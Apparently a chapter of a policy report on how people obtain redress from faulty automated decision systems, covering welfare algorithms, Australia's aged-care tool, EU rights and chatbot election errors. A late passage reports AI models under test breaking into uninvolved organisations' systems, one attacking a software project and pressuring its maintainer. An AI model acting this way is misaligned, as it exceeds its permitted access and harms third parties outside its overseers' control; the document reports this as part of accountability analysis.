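| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices the fault | Yes, government lawyers did before the launch | Yes, parents and their lawyer did by 2014 | Late for many people, who missed the questions |
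| Someone acts | Some appealed, while others paid or couldn't respond | Parents objected and went to court | Some appealed, and a group sued in 2015 |
| The act reaches the deployer | Yes, through staff and tribunal rulings | Yes, through objections, a memo and the Ombudsman | Yes, through appeals and the lawsuit |
| The act shows what is wrong | Yes, rulings rejected averaging itself | Yes for the Eindhoven cases, from 2017 at the latest | Partly, since each appeal concerned one case |
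| Ignoring it is costly | Not until the courts threatened the whole method | Not until the press and parliament took it up | Not until the federal lawsuit |
| The system can be changed, and is | Yes, in November 2019 | Yes, after the court changed its position in October 2019 | Automatic findings ended in August 2015 |

The Australian and Dutch governments were told about the fault years before they corrected it. A better complaints form would have done little, because both already had a written explanation from their own lawyers. They faced no consequences for ignoring it and, like other benefits agencies, saved money when a claimant gave up. Better information might have helped much more in Michigan, where nobody was reading the cases before the accusations went out.

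Individual appeals did not put enough pressure on agencies to end these practices, even when people won them. Each practice ended after an event that affected a whole class of cases at once, such as a lawsuit against the system or a decision of the highest court. This fits the earlier prediction that scattered errors rarely produce enough pressure. However, three famous scandals can't show how often agencies quietly fix faults after a few complaints, because those fixes don't lead to public inquiries.

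### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that would avoid such failures. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes how the city set out to avoid secrecy and biased algorithms after earlier Dutch scandals. The model, Smart Check, was meant to flag applications for social assistance that needed further investigation, which an employee would then carry out. It was trained on past cases and used 15 pieces of information about each application, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

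The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Council members opposed the system because they objected to treating people who ask for help as potential fraudsters and doubted that the city could make such a model fair. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research on the city, citizen participation played a crucial role in the model's development. The council could voice its objections but couldn't veto the project, and the city went on to a live pilot in 2023.

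Before the pilot, developers found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch, and they reweighted the training data to reduce this bias. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed early results had vindicated the approach. The city then ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. It measured how many applications the model flagged, whether those applications needed investigation, and whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

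According to the joint investigation by Trouw, Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, the model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The city's alderman for social affairs decided to stop, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024.

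The city found the bias because it had decided in advance to compare groups. A woman with an extra investigation on her file couldn't have known that women were getting too many of them, however determined she was to complain. Other deployers hadn't checked. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias.

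Stopping was also fairly easy because Smart Check was still a pilot. The city had not budgeted for large savings from the model and did not have years of past decisions to undo. Robodebt, by contrast, was a budget measure from the beginning, and admitting that averaging was unlawful meant paying back hundreds of millions of dollars. Agencies are more likely to act on bad news about a system if they look for it before they depend on the system.

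Amsterdam's decision shows that a deployer can abandon a faulty model without a lawsuit or a scandal. It doesn't prove that applicants are now better off, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who may have their own biases that nobody measures as carefully.

### The Universal Credit review model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model in a much larger programme. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In a Targeted Case Review, the department checks whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a claim picked for review may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud.

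The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviewed about 25,000 claims in 2022, the programme's first year, and the total has since passed one million, according to a DWP announcement. The department expects the reviews to stop £13.6 billion in incorrect payments by 2030. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect the programme to reach millions of people in the coming years. Their study, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, is based on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review.

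IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the DWP was testing an AI model to help select Universal Credit claims for review. The department says the model only helps with selection and that staff make all the decisions. Researchers warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged, and the test also raised concerns about transparency and the stress of being reviewed.

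Staff who check payslips can avoid the kind of error that MiDAS made automatically, but they can't undo an unfair selection of people for review. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each group are wrong. The model picks 20,000 people from the first group and 10,000 from the second, and within each group it does no better than chance. Even if staff then decide every case correctly, 19,000 people in the first group whose claims were correct have to go through a review, compared with 9,500 in the second.

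Staff would also find 1,000 incorrect claims in the first group and 500 in the second. Anyone who looked only at those totals would think the model was right to concentrate on the first group. The department would have to compare error rates, and ideally review some claims at random, to see that the groups were equally accurate.

The staff who decide may also know little about why a case has reached them. The campaign group Foxglove investigated an earlier DWP system that gave claimants a risk score. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that a human reviewed every case but that caseworkers didn't see the score. Hiding the score may stop staff from assuming that a high-scoring person is guilty, but it also makes it harder for them to notice that the scores are wrong.

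The department has known about possible bias for some time. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials told MPs there was bias in the AI system planned for case reviews, but that the system was still at an early stage of learning. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that the department separately defended its use of machine learning as "nothing to worry" about. Lim (2024) describes an internal fairness analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant problems in how an AI system handled Universal Credit claimants. The analysis became public only after a freedom of information request.

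In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the department for figures that would let outsiders judge its use of AI: how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age, sex, race or disability.

The answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It described other measures against fraud, including more staff and the extension of Targeted Case Reviews, and put overall benefit fraud at 2.2%. It contained none of the figures Spencer had asked for and didn't mention any test of a model for selecting reviews.

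The answer may be literally true, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation and a model that picks a claim for review doesn't send it "directly" to fraud investigators. But if a reviewer finds something suspicious and refers the claim, the model has helped to put the claimant under investigation. An MP who read only the answer could reasonably have concluded that there was no model to ask about. The department could disclose how many claims the model selects and how many turn out to be correct, broken down by group, without revealing details that might help a fraudster.

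A successful complaint about a review can change little. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant in Bristol, whom it calls Jane, whose doctor had told the department that she was a suicide risk. There is no evidence that a model selected her for review. Her first review began in August 2024, lasted almost a year and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. She complained to the Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that the department hasn't resolved. It found that the department had given her wrong advice and ordered it to apologise and pay her £250.

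The department started another review less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised when she complained, then restarted the review in March 2026. It ignored several of her requests to speak to its welfare team and misplaced one of her complaints. The restarted review ended in May, and another began on 12 November, again too soon. She says that when she rang the helpline, a member of staff asked what she was moaning about, since she was getting free money.

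About a week after she made another complaint, the examiner upheld her earlier one and recommended an apology and £100. The department told her the same day that she would face no more reviews.

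## Appeals, human overrides and ombudsmen

Terry Carney's rulings against Robodebt gave redress to people who appealed but did not correct the system, because his tribunal had power only over individual debts, not the method that produced them.

A body that hears complaints about an automated decision might be able to change the decision, the rule behind it, or the software that applies the rule, but most can change only the decision. Even that is difficult in Australia's aged-care system, because since November 2025 the trained assessor who interviews the person has had to accept the software's result.

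### How the aged-care tool classifies people

Support at Home is a government programme that pays for older Australians' care at home. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The tool includes 11 validated tests for things like memory, mobility and depression, and the assessor uses those the case requires. An algorithm then assigns a funding level, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

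The funding algorithm has three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law. The layers cover what the person can do, how much of the help they need is already provided, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the first two layers. The Rules don't include the regression equations that give each compounding factor a numerical weight.

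*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), calls the algorithm "rules-based". The algorithm is much closer to Robodebt's fixed calculation than to a large language model.

A hypothetical applicant, an 84-year-old woman, has begun to fall at night, and her daughter does her shopping. The tool puts the applicant at level 3, but the assessor, who has seen the stairs between her bed and her bathroom, thinks she needs level 4.

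### How assessors lost the override

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided, in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget, to stop assessors from overriding the aged care assessment tool. Early guidance had nevertheless promised assessors an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new limits took effect, the department issued a manual setting them out.

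Under the manual, assessors can still depart from the tool's result to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. If they recommend ongoing help at home, they must accept the level the tool gives. The software has an override function that prompts them for a reason, but the department said it would monitor its use as part of managing the assessment organisations' contracts.

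The department expected assessors to ask how they could know the algorithm was right, now that they couldn't apply their own judgement to the result. Its prepared answer was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. Those assessments came from a 2023 trial, and the department had asked a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. It did not review whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human. Taylor Fry also thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. Some tests had little data. For example, fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, had completed the depression scale, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for taking it.

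### From the decision letter to the tribunal

The woman first learns that she is at level 3 from a letter. To challenge the level well, she would need to know which answers put her there. She might find that the assessor had recorded one fall a month instead of one a week, or that the tool had counted her daughter's shopping as more help than it is. Without knowing the answers used, she can say only that the level seems too low.

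If the assessor made a mistake in the answers, the assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, can request a correction within 42 days. The procedure doesn't cover the assessor in this example, who made no mistake but disagrees with the result.

The woman can ask the department for an internal review within 28 days of receiving the letter. A registered supporter, someone officially recorded as helping her with aged care, can also ask. The review can't be requested by her assessor, who may be the only person who knows enough to see what went wrong.

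According to Liao, people have requested 989 reviews since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finished 606 of the 989. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. The other 65 cases are unexplained. People won 59% of the cases that the department decided, and 22% of all 606.

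The Rules don't let anyone approve a level of ongoing home support that differs from the tool's result. So the successful reviews probably corrected wrong or missing answers, and the tool then produced a different level. A reviewer who agreed with every answer but still thought level 3 was too low would have no obvious way to award level 4.

After an internal review, the woman can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced Carney's tribunal in 2024. The tribunal can hear new medical evidence and replace the department's decision with its own. Because it has to apply the same Rules, it can probably decide that she falls more often than the assessor recorded, but not that the Rules give too little to people who fall that often.

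Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme may create a similar problem. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme as moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after someone assesses a participant's needs. It isn't settled whether this will limit what a tribunal can change, and much depends on how the law treats the computer's figure. If the figure is a starting point, a tribunal can set a better one. If the law instead defines the correct budget as whatever the method produces, a tribunal could order a new assessment but couldn't raise a budget that was plainly too low.

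The table shows what each body could do for the woman with the falls.

| Step | Who can start it | What she can learn | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | The assessment delegate | Whether someone recorded an answer wrongly | Wrong answers in her case |
| Internal review | She or her registered supporter | The reviewer's reasons | Her level, if the Rules allow it |
| Tribunal | She, after the internal review | The department's documents about her case | Her level, if the Rules allow it |
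| Ombudsman | Anyone with a complaint about the department | How the department handled her case | Nothing directly, but it can recommend changes to the decision, the rule or the software |

Reviews and appeals also take time, and older people can deteriorate while they wait. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The Weekly Source (2026) reported that 98,606 people were waiting at the end of March 2026. A further 100,191 had been found eligible but were waiting for funding at their approved level. Even if the woman wins approval for level 4, she may still have to wait for the funding.

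### What the Ombudsman found

Families, assessors and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints about the tool. Some of the most serious concerned motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move and swallow within months. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent these cases were. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease. The pathway went beyond redress because it could also help future applicants who had never complained. However, people with other fast-moving illnesses would still depend on the old process.

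The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, had begun an investigation in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that he was examining the complaints, not the algorithm itself. MND Australia, a patient group, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that he might therefore miss the central problem. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews.

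In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information didn't adequately explain how their answers led to it.

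He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, more than three years after it reported. One was to give people a way to seek review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind the decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because the algorithm is simple enough to explain but outsiders can't check it without the equations. The department published more information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet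 clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 others from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or estimate how often they were wrong, so MND Australia's warning was partly justified.

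His main recommendation was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower way of escalating complex cases.

The government expects this review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. In July, the minister, Sam Rae, said assessment organisations should be the ones to start an escalation, in "a very small number of cases" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). Under that plan, the woman couldn't start one herself. Craig Gear, who leads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the idea "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer appeal rights.

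An opposition bill from Senator Anne Ruston would go further by letting qualified assessors vary the tool's result and requiring decision letters to explain how the tool was used. It would also let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. In November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, as Yesil (2026) reported in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

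### Would overrides make the results better?

The department argues that the result should be binding because people with similar needs should get similar funding. If two assessors would put the same woman at different levels, her care depends partly on which assessor she gets. Money for aged care is also limited, so funding that goes to people with generous assessors isn't available to others.

But consistency is worth less if the tool is consistently wrong. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* accepts that experts disagree, but says that each of the tool's 11 tests also has an error rate and that the errors compound. If an assessor used all 11 and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). The risk is probably lower in most assessments, because assessors don't use every test and many errors wouldn't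 change the level. The article also warns that the algorithm may award systematically less than experts would.

Whether overrides help depends on how often assessors change correct results. Suppose the tool assigns levels to 1,000 people and gets 100 of them wrong. Assessors fix 60 of those errors but wrongly change 3% of the 900 correct results, which adds 27 errors. The total falls from 100 to 67. If they wrongly changed 8%, they would add 72 errors and the total would rise to 112. In this example, overrides break even when assessors wrongly change about 6.7% of the correct results.

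Assessors may also defer to the machine. An assessor has good reasons to accept a result she doubts if she is busy, has to justify every departure from the machine's result, and works for an employer whose contract the department monitors. If assessors fixed only 5 of the 100 errors, the government could say that a human had approved every decision, while 95 people still had the wrong level.

The department could reduce both problems by asking assessors to record the level they think is right before they see the tool's answer. A second assessor could then examine a sample of the cases where the first assessor and the tool disagreed. If the first assessors were usually right, the department would have good reason to trust overrides. If one assessor disagreed with the tool far more often than her colleagues did, the department could check her work.

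These records could also lead to a correction. As Yesil notes, letting clinicians override the tool doesn't fix the flaws that caused the wrong results. Someone still has to look for patterns in the overrides and have the authority to change the algorithm.

### Recommendations that an agency can ignore

Unlike a tribunal hearing one person's appeal, an ombudsman can usually investigate a whole system, but has to persuade the agency to change it. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) followed up 77 recommendations from reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. Agencies had accepted 73 of them but implemented only 32 of those (44%). Some of the rest may have needed more time.

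Agencies may find it harder to refuse the Ombudsman when he finds that they have broken the law. In 2025 he investigated the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises Australian jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Brookes reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that agencies had wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 people's payments because they hadn't updated their processes and software after the law changed. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*.

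He made seven recommendations, including that the agencies quickly fix automation errors that could affect many people. Both agencies accepted the recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). He published a second report that December, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that applied to it in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

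In that case the software no longer matched the law, and the agencies could fix it themselves. In aged care, the law requires the department to use the software's result, so the Ombudsman had to ask for new legislation. A department can't pass a law, which may partly explain why it only "noted" his recommendation. The department could still publish the equations in full, give people better explanations and measure how often the tool is wrong.

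### Counting the errors that nobody appeals

An agency can measure how often a system is wrong by combining its appeal results with a random audit of decisions that nobody appealed.

Appeal outcomes alone don't give a sound estimate of how often a system is wrong. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions in a year, and people appeal 1,000 of them and win 600. Dividing 600 by 100,000 gives an error rate of 0.6%, but this assumes that every other decision was correct. Dividing 600 by 1,000 gives 60%, but applying that rate to all decisions assumes that the ones nobody appealed are about as often wrong as the ones people did.

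The agency then picks 500 of the 99,000 unappealed decisions at random, and independent staff find that 25 of them, or 5%, are wrong. This implies 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 further errors. Adding the 600 decisions overturned on appeal brings the total to about 5,550, so the system is wrong about 5.6% of the time and appeals found about 11% of its errors.

A sample of 500 leaves some uncertainty. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

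1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points either way. The number of undiscovered errors is therefore probably between about 3,100 and 6,800, and appeals found somewhere between 8% and 16% of the total. Even the most favourable of these figures means that at least five in six errors went unchallenged.

Repeating the audit every year would show whether a fall in appeals meant that the system had improved.

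Random audits often miss faults that affect few people. If one applicant in 1,000 had a particular disease, a random sample of 500 would have about a 61% chance of including no one with it. Complaints can reveal such a fault if the people affected have an organisation that compares their cases, as people with motor neurone disease did. An agency needs these complaints as well as audits, which show how many errors there are.

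The auditors also need a stricter standard than whether each level followed from the recorded answers. The aged-care tool would pass that test almost every time, because it applies its own rules correctly. A useful audit would send experienced assessors to visit people again without telling them what the tool had decided. Sending two assessors to some of these people would show how often experts disagree, so that the auditors didn't blame the tool for every difference.

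The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. Such a review would answer the question the Ombudsman left open.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

If the woman lived in the EU, she would have some rights that don't depend on an ombudsman. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule can still apply when a person signs the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score itself counted as a decision under Article 22 where lenders relied heavily on it.

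Article 22 makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, as it probably would for a care programme, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't list them. Her right to have a human reconsider the result would therefore depend largely on her country's legislation.

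She would have a stronger right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to learn which procedure and principles a company applied to their data in an automated decision, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. A useful explanation might be that she would have reached level 4 if the assessor had recorded weekly falls, and she could then check whether the assessor's entry about her falls was correct.

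Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, and it applies even if a human made the final decision. But it does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, because the Act's definition of AI excludes them. Robodebt's averaging would therefore fall outside it, and the aged-care tool might too.

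Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products and AI systems. The authority must take the complaint into account and can order changes to a system that breaks the rules, but it doesn't have to decide the complainant's case or award them anything. A complaint is therefore more likely than an appeal to get the system corrected, but less likely to get the complainant redress.

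The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, has made the timing of these rights less clear. It postponed the main duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. Until then, people also have fewer duties to cite in a complaint under Article 85.

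The wider Digital Omnibus package, still under negotiation, could change Article 22 as well. The European Commission proposed stating that a company may use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use but wouldn't remove the right to human intervention.

Most of these rights belong to the person the decision is about, but the decision may harm others too. If the woman gets too little help, her daughter may have to give up work to look after her. The daughter has no decision of her own to appeal. In the EU she could complain under Article 85 about a breach of the Act, but not about the harm itself.

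One proposal is to let people affected indirectly file complaints. The daughter could report how the decision had harmed her, and an assessor could report 20 similar cases without waiting for one of her clients to appeal. The organisation receiving these reports would have to protect clients' privacy and combine complaints about the same decision to avoid overcounting errors. It would also need the power to inspect the system, since a relative may describe the harm accurately without identifying its cause.

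## Courts, regulators and collective pressure

In Idaho, an algorithm cut the budgets of people who got care at home through the US Medicaid programme. Their legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to win a settlement. At an assumed $300 an hour, the case cost about $640,000. One person would have little reason to spend that to recover a few thousand dollars' worth of care, but 2,000 people sharing the cost would pay $320 each.

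*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) includes the case among 40 in which people called on an organisation to stop using an algorithm. Unlike an individual appeal, a collective channel lets one person or group act for many, including people who never noticed a problem.

### Lawsuits on behalf of many people

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. In the US and Australia, the case usually covers the others unless they opt out, so people who never complained can benefit. A test case concerns one person or a few, but the ruling can decide whether an agency may use a method on anyone. In both kinds of case, lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and a judge can order the agency to stop using the method.

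An Arkansas lawsuit ended the use of a harmful algorithm, but very few of the people harmed received compensation. The algorithm had sharply cut many disabled people's hours of care at home, and no official could explain the cuts. The state abandoned it three years after introducing it, after a court ruled against it. According to Johnson and colleagues, a settlement gave three plaintiffs $460,000, but hundreds of others whose care had been cut got nothing. The Idaho settlement provided better redress because it guaranteed people their original budgets.

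The Arkansas settlement cost the algorithm's developer, interRAI, nothing. Other customers could keep using the algorithm, so a ruling against one deployer may not correct the provider's product.

Johnson and colleagues found that systems stopped by courts or government enforcement took much longer to end than others, often several years. An agency can also concede a strong test case before a judge rules on the system's method, as happened with Robodebt. Many American companies' terms of service require customers to settle disputes individually in private arbitration, which blocks class actions.

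### What came before organisations gave up an algorithm

Johnson and colleagues started with cases they knew from research and searched the web for more. They also went through every incident that three public databases had posted before January 2024, consulted experts, and looked specifically for cases outside the US and Europe. They then chose 40 cases from different fields with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, and the other 16 were still in use.

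The campaigns tended to go through similar phases, though not always in order. Someone discovered the algorithm or the harm, and critics investigated it and publicised what they found. The owner then argued with the critics or ignored them, and eventually decided whether to repair the system, drop it or carry on.

Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop, often after publicity, rather than because a court or a law required it. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot of a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it. The reporters couldn't compel the department to act, but their story led US Senator Ron Wyden, whom the department could hardly ignore, to contact it immediately and ask about racial bias. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to drop the tool.

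Public information mattered a great deal because people can't object to a system they have never heard of. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before a report revealed it to the public. Missouri, by contrast, published its plans for a home-care algorithm in advance. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill in the proposed assessment for 1,200 patients and estimate who would lose care before anyone lost it. Early notice sometimes led owners to drop an algorithm before it could harm anyone.

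Johnson and colleagues found that complaints were less likely to lead to a fix when the system's owner handled them privately. Zoom responded this way when Madland's post about its failure to recognise his colleague's face spread widely. The company invited him to a call, and he came away believing that it was serious about fixing the problem, but other users couldn't know what it had promised.

Dropping a system often did little for the people it had already harmed. Most owners did not revisit past decisions. Employers, for example, did not look again at CVs that software had rejected. A product could also stay on the market under another name. PredPol, a predictive policing company, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. Dozens of other US cities had contracts with the company.

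The sample can't show how often harmful systems are abandoned. Suppose 1,000 harmful algorithms are in use, the public learns about 100 of them, and owners drop 60 of those and none of the rest. A study of the known cases would find that 60% were dropped, the same share as the sample's 24 out of 40, but the true figure would be 6%. The 16 surviving systems are useful for comparison, but they too had attracted critics and left a public record. A system that nobody campaigned against couldn't be in the sample, whether it was harmless or its victims never found out about it.

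The importance of publicity is also uncertain, since journalists may be drawn to campaigns that are already winning. Few owners explained their decisions, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

Even so, one of their comparisons fits the earlier welfare cases well. Algorithms in consumer products were dropped faster than those that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Chatbots were also much easier to drop than software built into a bureaucracy, which would immediately need another way to make its decisions.

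### Election answers that voters couldn't check

Outside testers can find faults that neither users nor journalists would notice. Before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, using real search phrases from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

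About a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted such a date might discover the error only after the real deadline had passed, too late for a complaint to help her. She would also have had no reason to suspect that other people were getting wrong dates.

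McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the test for NPR, the US public radio network. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots eventually gave lists of candidates to some of the imaginary voters, after first declining to recommend anyone. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR:

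- Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the nonprofit had done part of its testing through a connection meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with the website's and found them similar. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's instructions on voting advice.
- OpenAI objected that an experiment which "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" doesn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a reasonable criticism of NPR's test, but a weak one of a test that used ordinary search phrases.
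- Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.
- Meta, whose chatbot was only in NPR's test, said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade.

SpaceX, which makes Grok, didn't reply. The nonprofit could not force any company to fix its answers. It published these results eight days before the election, after voter registration had closed in many states.

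Repeating a test can at least show whether a fault has gone. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that the rate of factual errors fell between two rounds of testing, from 6.9% to zero for Google's AI and from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT, though the answers were often still incomplete. The testing may not have caused the improvement. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could seriously mislead voters. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The two groups used different questions and counted errors differently, so their rates aren't comparable.

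Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it 10,000 questions, but outsiders can't do that with a benefits agency's software. To test it, they need the agency's cooperation, a legal right to inspect it, or volunteers who will share their own cases. In Spain, where police used software to rate the risk of domestic violence, a nonprofit phoned women who had been assessed with it and asked about their experiences.

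### When the harmed person is a stranger

In 2026, several AI models under test entered or attacked the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents involving Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during one of its tests and pressured the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

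The public learned about Anthropic's four incidents from the company, but the affected organisations may have noticed them first. An organisation that saw an intrusion might have blamed an ordinary hacker, without knowing that an AI test had caused it. The testers had records of what their models had done.

The affected organisations had no subscription to cancel and no appeals procedure. They could complain to the tester, report the intrusion to the police or a regulator, or sue. Most of these options required them to know who was responsible, so prompt notice from the tester would have helped them more than a complaints form.

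Hirschman recognised that people who buy nothing from a firm may still protest when it harms them. The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps arose from this kind of voice. These apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The victims are mainly women and girls, and most do not use the apps themselves. A satisfied user may be the person doing the harm, so a provider relying on exit and ratings would conclude that its product was working well.

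The AI Act's new wording, quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, providers may not sell systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against making such material, and deployers may not use a system to make it.

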